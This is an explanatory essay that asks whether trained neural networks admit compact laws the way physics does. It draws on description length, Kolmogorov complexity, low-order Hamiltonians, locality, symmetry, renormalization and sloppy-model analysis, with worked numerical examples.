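# Why physical systems admit compact laws and whether trained neural networks do

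## What a compact law is, and what it would mean for a neural network to have one

A compact law is a description much shorter than the data or system it covers, from which someone can derive the system's behaviour. Newton's law of gravitation is the usual example. Kiefer (2014), in *On the Concept of Law in Physics*, writes it out in two short equations for any number of bodies pulling on one another. Put together, with each body's own mass cancelled from both sides, they read

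d²xᵢ/dt² = −G Σⱼ mⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) / |xᵢ − xⱼ|³

Here xᵢ is the position of body i, the sum runs over all the other bodies j with their masses mⱼ, and G is a constant of nature. Anyone who knows the mass of every body, and its position and velocity at one moment, can calculate how they all move afterwards. The same equation covers a thrown rock and the Moon. The physicist Eugene Wigner (1960) pointed out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* that Newton could check the law only to about 4 per cent, yet it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent.

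A neural network of the kind behind a chatbot is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which nobody chose by hand. A model with seven billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026, takes 112 billion bits to write out at sixteen bits per weight. Does the behaviour of such a network follow from something like Newton's equation, or is every faithful account of it nearly as long as the list of weights?

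### Networks, training and data

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer turns its results into probabilities, say 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog".

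Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network an example with a known answer and scores it by minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that answer, so a confident mistake gets a high score. The program then works out which way to move each weight to lower the score, moves them all a little that way, and goes on to the next examples, often for millions of rounds. For a language model, the answer is the next piece of a text.

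Researchers describe the source of the examples by a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible example. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) uses pictures of animals. The distribution p(x|y) gives the probability of each image x when the animal y is, for example, a cat. A classifier has to compute the reverse, p(y|x), which is the probability that the animal is a cat given the image.

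### Why short descriptions are rare

Most functions have no short description, which can be proved by counting. A Boolean function takes n yes-or-no inputs and returns a single yes or no. There are 2^n possible combinations of inputs, and the output for each can be chosen freely, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. With three inputs, the table of outputs has 8 rows and there are 256 functions. Only 2^k descriptions are k bits long, so giving every function its own description requires about 2^n bits for nearly all of them, which is the length of the full table of outputs. Lin and colleagues observe that for n above 260, this is more bits than there are atoms in the universe (about 10^78).

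A cleverer naming scheme doesn't help, because it can give short names to some functions only by taking them from others. Fewer than one in 2^c strings of a given length has a description at least c bits shorter than the string itself (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). A Boolean function of ten inputs is a table of 1,024 bits, and fewer than one in a million of those tables can be shortened by even 20 bits.

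Very few functions can be written on a page, so when one can, that needs explaining. This applies to recognising cats as well as to gravitation. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images of a million pixels, far too many to store a table with a cat probability for each, yet networks with only millions of weights can recognise cats. In that sense, every working network is already a compact description compared with the table it replaces. Saying that the network has a compact law is a much stronger claim, because it requires a description much shorter than the weights.

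### Measuring length in bits

We can compare such claims by description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program prints it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly just contains the string. The third also looks random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and a good code can use that imbalance alone to compress it to roughly 7,200 bits.

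For a model H and data D, the total is

L(H) + L(D|H), with L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H)

Grünwald applies this to a table of drop heights and the times an object took to land. Listing the coefficients of the quadratic that expresses Newton's law, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones takes much less space than the raw table. The first term penalizes laws that need many coefficients. A polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points, so a hundred coefficients can fit a hundred measurements perfectly without making the description any shorter.

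The second term is, up to a change of units, the loss that training reduces. Nothing in the basic training procedure penalizes L(H), the length of the network itself. If trained networks turn out to be simpler than their weight counts suggest, something other than a penalty on length must explain it.

The length of the shortest possible description of some data is its Kolmogorov complexity, defined as the length of the shortest program that prints the data and stops. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, though for small data sets that constant can matter a good deal. A worse problem is that no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Finding a short description proves that one exists, but a failed search proves very little. Finzi and colleagues recall a 1974 theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which says that any given formal system has a constant,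 often no more than a few thousand bits, such that no proof in the system can establish that a particular string needs a program longer than that. So nobody will prove that a particular trained network lacks a compact law without restricting the kind of program or its running time. Without such a restriction, sceptics can only collect failed attempts and reasons to expect more of them.

### Data, function and mechanism

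When people argue over whether a network is "simple", they may be referring to the process that generates its data, the function it computes, or its mechanism. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, and the mechanism is how the network's weights compute that mapping. Any of these can have a short description even if another does not.

Tic-tac-toe illustrates the difference between a network's function and its mechanism. The game allows 255,168 different courses of play, yet three rules, ranked by importance, are enough never to lose, according to *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). A network could play flawlessly by computing something like those rules, or by storing a separate reply for every position. If two such networks made the same move every time, no test of their play could tell them apart, even though only the first would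 have a short mechanism. A short description of a network's function therefore doesn't guarantee a short mechanism, although a short mechanism does guarantee a short description of the function, since one can always run the mechanism.

The link from data to function is looser than it looks, too. Bayes' theorem turns a description of how images arise into a classifier:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′)

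where the sum runs over all the candidate animals y′. Lin and colleagues expect p(x|y) to be the simpler distribution, because it often follows from a physical law or from a generative model with few free parameters. On paper, then, a short account of the data yields a short account of the ideal classifier. The catch is computing time. Finzi and colleagues illustrate it with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a rule a few lines long. An observer with unlimited computing power predicts the grid by running the rule. An observer with less does better to learn the shapes that emerge, such as the "gliders" that crawl across the grid, and how these move and collide, which can add up to more structure than the rule contains. A network gets a fixed budget of computation per answer and is in the second observer's position.

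Conversely, a network that reports the average brightness of photographs computes a very short function of very complicated data.

### A short recipe and a short explanation

A trained network always has one short description, which is the instructions for making it. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, though the trained network has millions of weights. The same is true of language models. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes a script by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, in about 200 lines of Python. Its opening comment reads: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." With the code, the training data and the random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices, including the starting weights),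 anyone can rebuild the network exactly.

The same recipe may not produce exactly the same network on a different machine. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of adding, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that different chips use different orders. The resulting tiny differences can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit in the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. But engineers can make the arithmetic repeatable. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 built a training system that is deterministic from end to end, and the method in *CertiSum* (2026) keeps training states identical bit for bit across AMD and NVIDIA chips. The recipe then has to include the order of the additions, which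 adds little to its length.

The length of the whole recipe depends on the data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained only on the rules and its own play, with no human games. Its recipe is short, so the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity, however many weights it has. Finzi and colleagues think this measure misses what AlphaZero learned, and they count only programs that run within a time limit. For a language model, the recipe includes the training text, which typically takes up far more bits than the weights, so the complete recipe doesn't compress the weights.

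A fairer method counts the bits needed to send the text as the network learns. Suppose a sender and a receiver train identical copies of a network, and the sender encodes each new piece of text using the network's current predictions. Early pieces take more bits than later ones because the predictions improve. Finzi and colleagues add up the early bits in excess of the final level to estimate the information that went into the weights. They acknowledge that the step from excess bits to information rests on a heuristic argument, but the method avoids counting bits for every weight as if it were independent of the rest.

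Someone can have the recipe without knowing how the network works. If asked why the network labelled a certain photograph "dog", they could retrain it and get "dog" again, but they still couldn't explain the label. Lillicrap and Kording make the same complaint about the weights, since researchers can inspect every number and operation and still can't say how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog. They do value the recipe, because people who understand a learning rule can vary it and use it on new problems, and they allow that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly. Unlike the recipe, such a language would have to let people work out what the network will do with a new input, or after some part is removed, without retraining or running it.

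### Laws and initial conditions

Newton's equation is short partly because it doesn't specify which bodies exist, where they are now or how fast they move. Wigner stressed that laws of nature are conditional statements: if the bodies are here and moving like this, then they will accelerate like that. Explaining why the Moon's orbit is nearly a circle, or why there are planets at all, is left to geologists and astronomers, who "have a hard time" with it. In a passage reprinted by Brading and Castellani (2003), in *Classic texts*, Wigner called the division between laws and initial conditions an artifice. People assign the complications of the world to the initial conditions, and what remains is regular enough to have simple laws. In his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963), which Kiefer quotes, he described this separation as the surprising discovery of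 Newton's age. He called the laws "precise beyond anything reasonable" and said that physicists know next to nothing about the initial conditions.

A full description of a physical system includes a law and the numbers the law takes as input, but when physicists call a law compact, they count only the length of the law. For the Sun and eight planets, the equation needs 63 numbers before it can predict anything: nine masses, plus three coordinates of position and three of velocity for each body. A litre of air needs more than 10^23. In Grünwald's table of falling objects, the law shortens the description of the times but not of the heights. Compactness also depends on which quantity the law describes. Wigner remarked that there is a simple expression for a planet's acceleration but none for its position or velocity.

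We should separate rules from particulars in a network too. Lillicrap and Kording list some of what adults know about balloons: they consist of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. A language model can reproduce many such facts, and no law will yield them, just as Newton's equation doesn't yield the mass of Jupiter. A network should still count as having a compact law if someone can split the contents of its weights into a short set of rules and a store of particulars. In physics, the user supplies the particulars as numbers to put into the equation. Training a network stores rules and facts in the same weights without marking which is which, so someone would have to find the split that physicists got from Newton.

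Wigner named two circumstances that make the split possible in physics. First, the relevant initial conditions are often few. How long a heavy rock takes to fall depends on the height, not on whether it is raining or who dropped it. Second, the same conditions give the same result everywhere and at all times. The counterparts in a network would be an output that depends on a handful of internal quantities and a computation that stays the same across inputs. If a network applied a different rule to every kind of input, describing it would require listing every rule.

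## How locality, symmetry and low polynomial order shorten physical laws

Lin and colleagues turn conditions like Wigner's into a count of the numbers that a law needs. They work with the Hamiltonian, which in physics is the energy of a system as a function of its variables, such as the positions and momenta of its parts. When a system has settled to a steady temperature T (in units of energy), the probability of a state x is proportional to e^(−E(x)/T), so states become rarer as their energy rises. The logarithm of the probability gives back the energy, apart from a constant and a change of sign and units. Statistical physicists therefore use the word for the negative logarithm of any probability:

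H(x) = −ln p(x)

Photographs of cats have a Hamiltonian in this sense, a function of the pixel values that is low for images a camera pointed at cats is likely to record and very high for television static. A short formula for that function would be a compact law of cat photographs.

### Counting coefficients

To compare Hamiltonians, write each one as a power series in its n variables:

H(x) = h + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

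The degree of a term is the number of variables multiplied together in it. Stating the law requires listing the coefficients h. With n variables, there are (n+d)!/(n!d!) coefficients up to degree d, because each term is a choice of d factors from the n variables and the number 1, with repeats allowed. Ten variables have 66 coefficients up to degree 2. A thousand variables have 501,501 up to degree 2, about 168 million up to degree 3 and 42 billion up to degree 4.

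If the variables are n bits, squaring one changes nothing, so the series ends after 2^n terms. A polynomial with 2^n terms can represent any function of n bits, but it is no shorter than the full table of outputs. Polynomials help only when most of the coefficients are zero or equal to one another.

Hamiltonians in physics are usually polynomials of low degree. The energy of a weight on a spring is quadratic in position and momentum, and Maxwell's equations for light also have a quadratic Hamiltonian. In the talk *Connections between physics and deep learning*, Tegmark (2017) puts the equations of fluid flow at degree 3. The standard model of particle physics reaches degree 4 because of the Higgs particle.

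Lin and colleagues give several reasons for such low degrees. One is perturbation, the study of small departures from a resting state. The potential energy of a pendulum at angle θ is proportional to 1 − cos θ, which expands to θ²/2 − θ⁴/24 + …. For a swing of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the second term is less than a thousandth of the first, so a quadratic approximation is enough. At 2 radians, the second term is a third of the first, and the approximation is no longer accurate.

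The central limit theorem is another reason for low polynomial order. A quantity that sums many small independent contributions has a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic.

The argument from maximum entropy starts with a scientist who knows only certain averages, say of each variable and of each product of two variables. Call these quantities f₁, f₂ and so on. Many distributions share the known averages, and the scientist picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond them. Maximizing −Σ p ln p under these constraints, with one multiplier λ for each, gives

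H(x) = constant + Σₖ λₖ fₖ(x)

The Hamiltonian then contains exactly the products whose averages the scientist knew. If nobody measured products of more than two variables, its degree is 2. We learn less about the world from this reason than from the others, because the low degree comes from what someone chose to measure. Lin and colleagues also appeal to renormalization, which tends to make higher-order terms negligible at large scales.

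### From half a million coefficients to three

Lin and colleagues show the combined effect with a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. For n = 1,000, a Hamiltonian of degree 2 has the 501,501 coefficients counted above: one for the constant, 1,000 for the linear terms, 1,000 for the squares, and 499,500 for the products of two different pressures.

Locality removes most of the products. If each pressure interacts directly only with the ones just before and after it, terms like x₁x₇₀₀ disappear, leaving 999 products of neighbours such as x₁x₂. Together with the linear terms and squares, that makes 3n − 1 coefficients, or 2,999. This count omits the constant, which the other coefficients determine because probabilities must sum to 1. The paper gives 2n for this step. In his talk, Tegmark goes from 66 coefficients to 20 for n = 10. His 20 includes one coupling of each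 pressure to itself and one to a neighbour, but no linear terms. Under either convention, the number of coefficients now grows in proportion to n instead of n².

Symmetry removes nearly all the rest. The physics of air doesn't change during the recording, so the coefficient of x₁x₂ should equal that of x₇₀₀x₇₀₁. Three numbers remain:

H(x) = a Σ xᵢ + b Σ xᵢ² + c Σ xᵢxᵢ₊₁

The same three would work for a recording of a million pressures, much as Newton's equation works for any number of bodies. According to Lin and colleagues, the same constraints leave the standard model with only 32 continuous parameters.

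But three numbers are too few to describe a real voice. Under this formula, the correlation between two pressures shrinks by the same factor with every step between them, which describes a hiss without a pitch. A pure tone obeys xᵢ₊₁ = 2cos(ω)xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, where ω sets the pitch. Each pressure depends on the previous two, so the formula needs one more coefficient to couple pressures two steps apart. Because of locality and symmetry, each extension of the range adds only one number to the law, regardless of the recording's length.

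### How a Hamiltonian becomes a classifier

Suppose that a network has to tell from a recording x which speaker y is talking. Bayes' theorem supplies the ideal classifier, as it did for pictures of animals. With H_y(x) = −ln p(x|y) and μ_y = −ln p(y), it reads

p(y|x) = e^(−H_y(x) − μ_y) / Σ e^(−H_y′(x) − μ_y′)

where the sum runs over all candidates y′. Machine-learning researchers call this operation softmax: exponentiate every number in a list, then divide each by the total. It is the usual last step of a classifier. If the Hamiltonian is 10 for one speaker and 12 for another, and both are equally likely beforehand, the first gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If the first speaker talks only a tenth of the time, μ changes and the answer drops to 0.45.

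So a network that computes H_y(x) for every candidate needs only one more standard layer to give the best possible answer. Any term that adds the same amount to every candidate's Hamiltonian cancels in the division, so the network doesn't need to compute it.

In the three-coefficient formula, each speaker has their own a, b and c, but the formula uses the recording only through the sums Σxᵢ, Σxᵢ² and Σxᵢxᵢ₊₁. A network could compute these three sums, then use three weights and one constant per speaker in its last layer, or 40 numbers for ten speakers. This is a small example of the first circumstance Wigner named, in which the outcome depends on only a few quantities.

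### Multiplying with four neurons

The sums contain products such as xᵢxᵢ₊₁, but a layer's units, called neurons, multiply inputs by weights, not by other inputs. Lin and colleagues show that four neurons with the same nonlinear function σ are enough to multiply two numbers u and v.

Near zero, a smooth σ has the expansion σ(w) = σ₀ + σ₁w + σ₂w²/2 + σ₃w³/6 + …. In σ(w) + σ(−w) the odd terms cancel, which leaves 2σ₀ + σ₂w² plus terms of fourth order and above. Do this once with w = u + v and once with w = u − v, then subtract. The constants cancel, and what remains is σ₂[(u + v)² − (u − v)²] = 4σ₂uv. Therefore

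uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / 4σ₂

Each σ in the bracket is one neuron. The method works for any smooth σ whose second derivative σ₂ is nonzero somewhere. If σ₂ is zero at the origin, adding a constant to the input moves the expansion to a point where it isn't.

The exponential function is a convenient test because σ₂ = 1 and the formula simplifies to sinh(u)·sinh(v). For 0.1 × 0.1 it gives 0.010033, an error of a third of a per cent. For 1 × 1 it gives 1.38, an error of 38 per cent, but scaling the inputs down reduces the error. For example, dividing 3 and 4 by 100, applying the gate and multiplying the result by 10,000 gives 12.005. Dividing them by 1,000 and multiplying the result by 1,000,000 gives 12.00005.

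Greater accuracy thus needs smaller inputs and larger output weights, and perfect accuracy would need infinite weights. On real computers, rounding limits accuracy much earlier. In the common sixteen-bit number format, which keeps about three decimal digits, the calculation scaled by 1,000 returns 0 because rounding removes the tiny differences between the exponentials.

The gate also fails when σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Then σ(w) + σ(−w) is |w|, and the bracket gives twice the smaller of two positive numbers, whatever the larger one is. A ReLU network has to approximate a curve with straight segments, and needs more neurons for more accuracy. Bits are easier to multiply than continuous numbers. A product of bits is 1 only if all of them are 1, so a single neuron can compute it by checking whether their sum equals the number of bits.

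At four neurons per product, the nearest-neighbour Hamiltonian for 1,000 pressures takes about 8,000 neurons, while the general quadratic one takes about two million. Symmetry allows further savings because the network can use the same weights at every position, which is called a convolution. A fast algorithm computes a linear convolution of n numbers in about n log₂ n multiplications, compared with n² for an arbitrary linear map. For n = 1,000, that is roughly 10,000 instead of a million.

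This shows that a small network for a simple Hamiltonian exists, but not that training would find it. Tegmark distinguishes what a network can express, how many neurons it needs and how quickly it can learn, and says his talk deals with the first two.

### Losing simplicity by changing variables

Lin and colleagues don't expect low-order polynomials in every application. They warn that discarding some of the variables from data generated by a very simple Hamiltonian will usually leave the rest with a quite complicated distribution. Recording arbitrary functions of the variables instead of the variables themselves generally produces "a mess".

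This happens in the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Its variables are spins on a square grid, each either +1 or −1, and its Hamiltonian contains only products of neighbours, −K sᵢsⱼ. Suppose one spin is not recorded. Summing the probabilities over its two values gives the distribution of the others, which contains the factor 2cosh[K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)], where s₁ to s₄ are the missing spin's four neighbours. The logarithm of this factor contains a product for every pair among the four and a product of all four. For K = 0.5, the new pair terms have magnitude 0.17 and the fourfold term 0.05. Omitting one spin has therefore raised the degree from 2 to 4 and created interactions between spins that aren't neighbours. Omitting many spins spreads such terms across the grid.

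A change of variables can also hide locality without losing any information. For example, shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way preserves all the data, but adjacent pixels are no longer more closely related than distant ones.

A change of variables can also make a law local and low-order. Newton's law of gravitation, in the form given earlier, is neither local nor polynomial, since every body pulls on every other at any distance and the energy of each pair is proportional to 1/r. It is short because one function covers all the pairs. Physicists can rewrite it using a gravitational field that fills space, and then the energy is quadratic in the field and involves only neighbouring points. Low order and locality therefore depend on the choice of variables as well as the system, and for photographs or text nobody knows in advance which choice is right.

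Lin and colleagues make a probabilistic claim. Someone who considered all polynomials up to some high degree equally probable would expect nearly every Hamiltonian to have the highest degree, and the record of physics suggests that this expectation would probably be wrong. They add that a trained network wouldn't exactly reproduce even a polynomial Hamiltonian, because the data are limited, perfect accuracy would require infinite weights, and training often misses the best solution. Inspecting the weights may therefore not reveal whether the underlying Hamiltonian is simple. Some failed searches for simplicity in the weights thus wouldn't count against the argument, but the argument also predicts little about what researchers will find inside a network.

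### Photographs

The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, accept that the structure of the data explains much of neural networks' success. But they ask what simple functions from physics have to do with recognising dogs, and doubt that low-order Hamiltonians are the relevant structure for images.

Some of the evidence comes from photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. The variation in brightness at spatial frequency k (the number of light-dark cycles per degree of view) fell off as 1/k^1.81. The distribution of contrasts also kept its shape when they averaged the pixels over blocks of up to 32 by 32. A local Hamiltonian with a single coefficient, which adds up the squared differences between adjacent pixels, predicts 1/k² on scales much larger than a pixel. This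 is close to the measured exponent, so a short formula nearly reproduces the correlations between pairs of pixels.

But images drawn from that formula are Gaussian and look like clouds. Real photographs contain extreme contrasts far more often than a Gaussian allows, because brightness changes little within an object and jumps at its edge. Ruderman reproduced the scaling with a model in which cardboard shapes of random sizes and shades of grey fall onto the ground and partly cover one another. The shapes don't interact, so the model is about as simple as it could be in terms of their sizes, positions and shades. A photograph records only the top shape at each point, which is a case of the lost variables that Lin and colleagues warned about.

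Batterman and Woodward argue that correlations between pairs of pixels are enough to separate one object from another, but that telling a dog from a cat takes correlations among three or more pixels. With the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, they tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reduced to black and white. For each digit, they computed how often two pixels a given distance apart are both white, then did the same for three pixels. The three-pixel plots looked distinctly more different from digit to digit than the two-pixel plots, but they judged this by eye and gave no classification score.

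Even if they are right, the result is stronger evidence against Gaussians than against low-order Hamiltonians. A Gaussian has no structure beyond its means and pair correlations, so a need for three-pixel correlations would rule out a quadratic Hamiltonian for continuous brightness values, but a cubic or quartic one could still work. The order of the correlations in the data can also exceed the degree of the Hamiltonian. The Ising model has only pair products in its Hamiltonian, yet groups of four spins show correlations that the pairs don't account for.

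For images, dependence between distant pixels is a greater obstacle to a short formula than high polynomial degree. A polynomial of degree 4 in a million pixels can have about 4 × 10^22 coefficients, and only strict locality would reduce these to a manageable number. But the relative position of a cat's ear and tail matters, even though they may be 500 pixels apart. Symmetry holds in part, since a cat moved to the left is still a cat, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9. For images, Lin and colleagues rely less on a short formula for pixels than on the sequence of simple steps that produces a picture. *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a thesis from 2025, likewise names locality and compositionality (building complicated things from simpler parts) as the two key principles for deep learning.

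One check is how well neural networks handle data that lack these properties. The columns of a spreadsheet have no natural order, so neighbouring columns may be unrelated, and values can jump from one to the next. Batterman and Woodward cite comparisons from 2022 in which neural networks did worse on such tables than methods based on decision trees. This fits the view that networks benefit from local, smooth data, though it isn't evidence about polynomial degree.

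### Text

Lin and colleagues concede that drawings, text and music may have more complex Hamiltonians than simple physical systems, but still expect them to resemble natural data much more than random functions. This is a modest claim, since almost anything with a pattern is far from random.

Text needs a long formula even under the most favourable assumptions. Words are categories, so multiplying or averaging them has no meaning, and the variables have to be bits that record which word is at each position. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has around 128,000 of them. A Hamiltonian that contains only pairs of adjacent tokens and is the same at every position still needs a coefficient for each possible pair, or about 16 billion coefficients, compared with three for air pressure under the same three assumptions.

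Text is not local either. A sequence in which each symbol depends directly only on the one before it is a Markov chain, the counterpart of the nearest-neighbour Hamiltonian. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one symbol saves in describing another. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) proves that it falls exponentially with distance in a Markov chain that mixes freely among its states, and that no Markov chain produces a power law. In the paper's samples of English and French, mutual information fell roughly as a power law. Between distances of 1 and 60 symbols, an exponential such as e^(−d/6) shrinks by a factor of about 19,000, while a power law such as 1/√d shrinks by a factor of less than 8. Giving the chain a longer memory is impractical, because with only four symbols and a memory of 1,000 steps it would need more than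 10^602 parameters.

Lin and Tegmark acknowledge that much of the long-range information in these measurements seems to come from poems in the French sample and web formatting in the Wikipedia sample. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduced the Wikipedia result but questioned whether the method properly detects a power law in ordinary prose.

Pairs of symbols may be the wrong thing to measure. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used probabilities from the language model LLaMA 3.1 405B to estimate how much information the first half of a passage carries about the second. In old books and Wikipedia, this information grew as a power of the passage's length, over thousands of tokens. In a Markov chain it couldn't grow without limit, because the first half can influence the second only through the last token before the break. With 128,000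 possible tokens, that caps the shared information at 17 bits. If each token depended directly on the previous hundred, the cap would be 1,700 bits. Sustained growth would eventually exceed any such cap.

Lin and Tegmark compared text to a magnet at its critical temperature, where correlations also follow a power law. Chen and colleagues call this kind of comparison misleading, because in a one-dimensional critical system the information shared by two halves grows only with the logarithm of the length. Their estimates depend on how closely the model's probabilities match those of real text. Earlier estimates of the power law's exponent ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95.

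## How the separation of scales shortens physical laws

An engineer who designs a water pipe needs to know the viscosity of water, but not the angle between the two bonds in a water molecule. The angle affects the viscosity, but once someone has measured the viscosity, knowing the angle doesn't improve any prediction about the pipe. Physicists call this a separation of scales, meaning that large-scale behaviour depends on small-scale detail only through a few quantities. It can further shorten a law that is still too long after locality, symmetry and low polynomial order have shortened it.

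Renormalization is the standard way to find those few quantities. A physicist averages over the finest detail, works out how the law's parameters must change to describe what remains, and repeats.

### Averaging an image block by block

Lin and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy model of images. Let φ be the brightness at each point, measured from mid-grey. The Hamiltonian is

H = ∫ [c₀φ² + c₁(∇φ)² + c₂(∇²φ)² + …] d²r

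where the integral adds up contributions from the whole image, ∇φ is the slope of the brightness, ∇²φ is its curvature, and later terms contain higher derivatives. A low H means a likely image, so a large c₁ makes steep changes in brightness rare. The formula is local, quadratic and the same everywhere, but its list of coefficients never ends.

Now replace every block of b × b pixels with its average, and treat the blocks as the pixels of a smaller image. The Hamiltonian keeps its form, but the coefficients change for two reasons. Each new pixel stands for b² old ones, which multiplies every coefficient by b². Slopes also get steeper, because brightness that rises by 1 per old pixel rises by b per new pixel. To compensate, the coefficient of the squared slope has to shrink by b², that of the squared curvature by b⁴, and so on. Together these give

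cᵢ′ = b^(2−2i) cᵢ

With b = 2, each round multiplies c₀ by 4, leaves c₁ alone and divides c₂ by 4. Five rounds multiply c₂ by 1/1,024 and c₃ by less than a millionth. For an image that starts with c₀ = 0.001 and c₁ = c₂ = 1, the coefficients develop as follows:

| Rounds | Block size in original pixels | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 × 32 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.001 |
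| 10 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,049 | 1 | 0.000001 |

Physicists call a parameter relevant if it grows under renormalization and irrelevant if it shrinks. Many use "marginal" for one that stays the same, like c₁, though Lin and colleagues count it as relevant. "Irrelevant" here only means irrelevant at large scales. Describing the fine texture of the image requires c₂, but c₀ and c₁ are enough to describe the blocks.

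If c₀ is exactly zero, the image has the same statistics at every block size, which was nearly true of the photographs from the New Jersey park. If c₀ is not zero, it eventually dominates, however small it was at the start. In the example, brightness is correlated over a distance of about √(c₁/c₀), or 32 pixels. Blocks much larger than that are nearly independent.

This is consistent with the earlier warning that discarding variables makes a simple Hamiltonian messy, because most of the added terms are weak. In the Ising model, leaving out every other spin creates the new pair and fourfold terms described earlier, and further rounds add more. But Lin and colleagues note that when physicists group spins into blocks, each block interacts, to high accuracy, only with its nearest neighbours.

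At the critical temperature, where a magnet loses its magnetization, repeated rounds also bring a wide range of starting coefficients to the same final values, called a fixed point. The fixed point may have many coefficients, but different materials share them, so nobody has to measure them for each material. Only two quantities drive a magnet away from the fixed point: the magnetic field and the difference between the magnet's temperature and the critical temperature.

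### Measuring which parameters matter

For most systems, nobody knows how to calculate the new parameters after each round. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) therefore kept the original parameters and calculated how accurately an observer could infer them from increasingly coarse data. If a parameter hardly affects the coarse data, the observer can't infer it accurately, but also doesn't need its exact value to predict those data.

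They measured this with the Fisher information matrix. For a model with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, which gives each possible observation x a probability P(x), its entries are

g_μν = −Σₓ P(x) ∂² ln P(x) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν

A small change δθ in the parameters moves the model's predictions by a squared distance of Σ g_μν δθ_μ δθ_ν, where a distance of 1 is roughly the smallest change an observer can distinguish from noise. If the model predicts measurements yᵢ with independent errors of size 1, g_μν is the sum over measurements of (∂yᵢ/∂θ_μ)(∂yᵢ/∂θ_ν).

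The eigenvectors of this matrix are independent combinations of the parameters. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how strongly the data depend on that combination. Halving an eigenvalue doubles the data needed to determine the combination with the same precision.

*Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a sum of two exponentials, y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t). This could be the total amount left of two radioactive substances that decay at different rates. Suppose the rates are 1 and 1.2, and someone measures the total at times 1, 2 and 3. One eigenvalue is then about 280 times the other. The large one corresponds to raising both rates, which makes the total fall faster. The small one corresponds to raising one rate and lowering the other, which changes the total very little because the two effects nearly cancel. Determining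 the second combination as precisely as the first would take about 280 times as much data. For the same reason, a model with a single rate of about 1.09 for both substances reproduces all three totals to within about 0.1 per cent of the starting amount.

A sloppy model is one whose predictions depend strongly on a few parameter combinations and hardly at all on the rest. The eigenvalues that measure this dependence typically span many powers of ten and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If they span ten powers of ten, the least influential combination takes ten billion times as much data to determine as the most influential. Quinn and colleagues' examples include a neural network and models of cell signalling, combustion, body clocks, the oxidation of meat and power grids.

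### Particles that hop

Machta and colleagues tested whether separation of scales produces this pattern in a model of particles on a line of sites. At each time step, a particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites left or right, with probabilities given by seven parameters. The number of particles grows if the parameters add up to more than 1 and shrinks if they add up to less. All particles start at one site, and an observer later counts how many are at each site.

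After one step, each parameter can be read directly from the count at one site. All seven eigenvalues equal 1, so every parameter matters equally and no shorter description would work. When all seven parameters are set to 1/7, the eigenvalues range from 2.7 to 0.04 after two steps and cover many orders of magnitude by the seventh. If there is no drift, the eigenvalues at late times scale with the number of steps t as t^1.5, t^0.5, t^−0.5, t^−1.5 and so on.

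The growing eigenvalues belong to the rate R at which the number of particles changes and the drift v, which is their average speed. The next belongs to the diffusion constant D, which measures how fast they spread out. These three make up the diffusion equation for the density of particles ρ:

∂ρ/∂t = Rρ − v ∂ρ/∂x + D ∂²ρ/∂x²

The remaining combinations describe finer features of the distribution, such as its lopsidedness, and become increasingly hard to detect. They never enter the equation because diffusion always outweighs them. R is zero if particles can't appear or vanish, and v is zero if left and right are equivalent, but D can't be zero if the motion is random.

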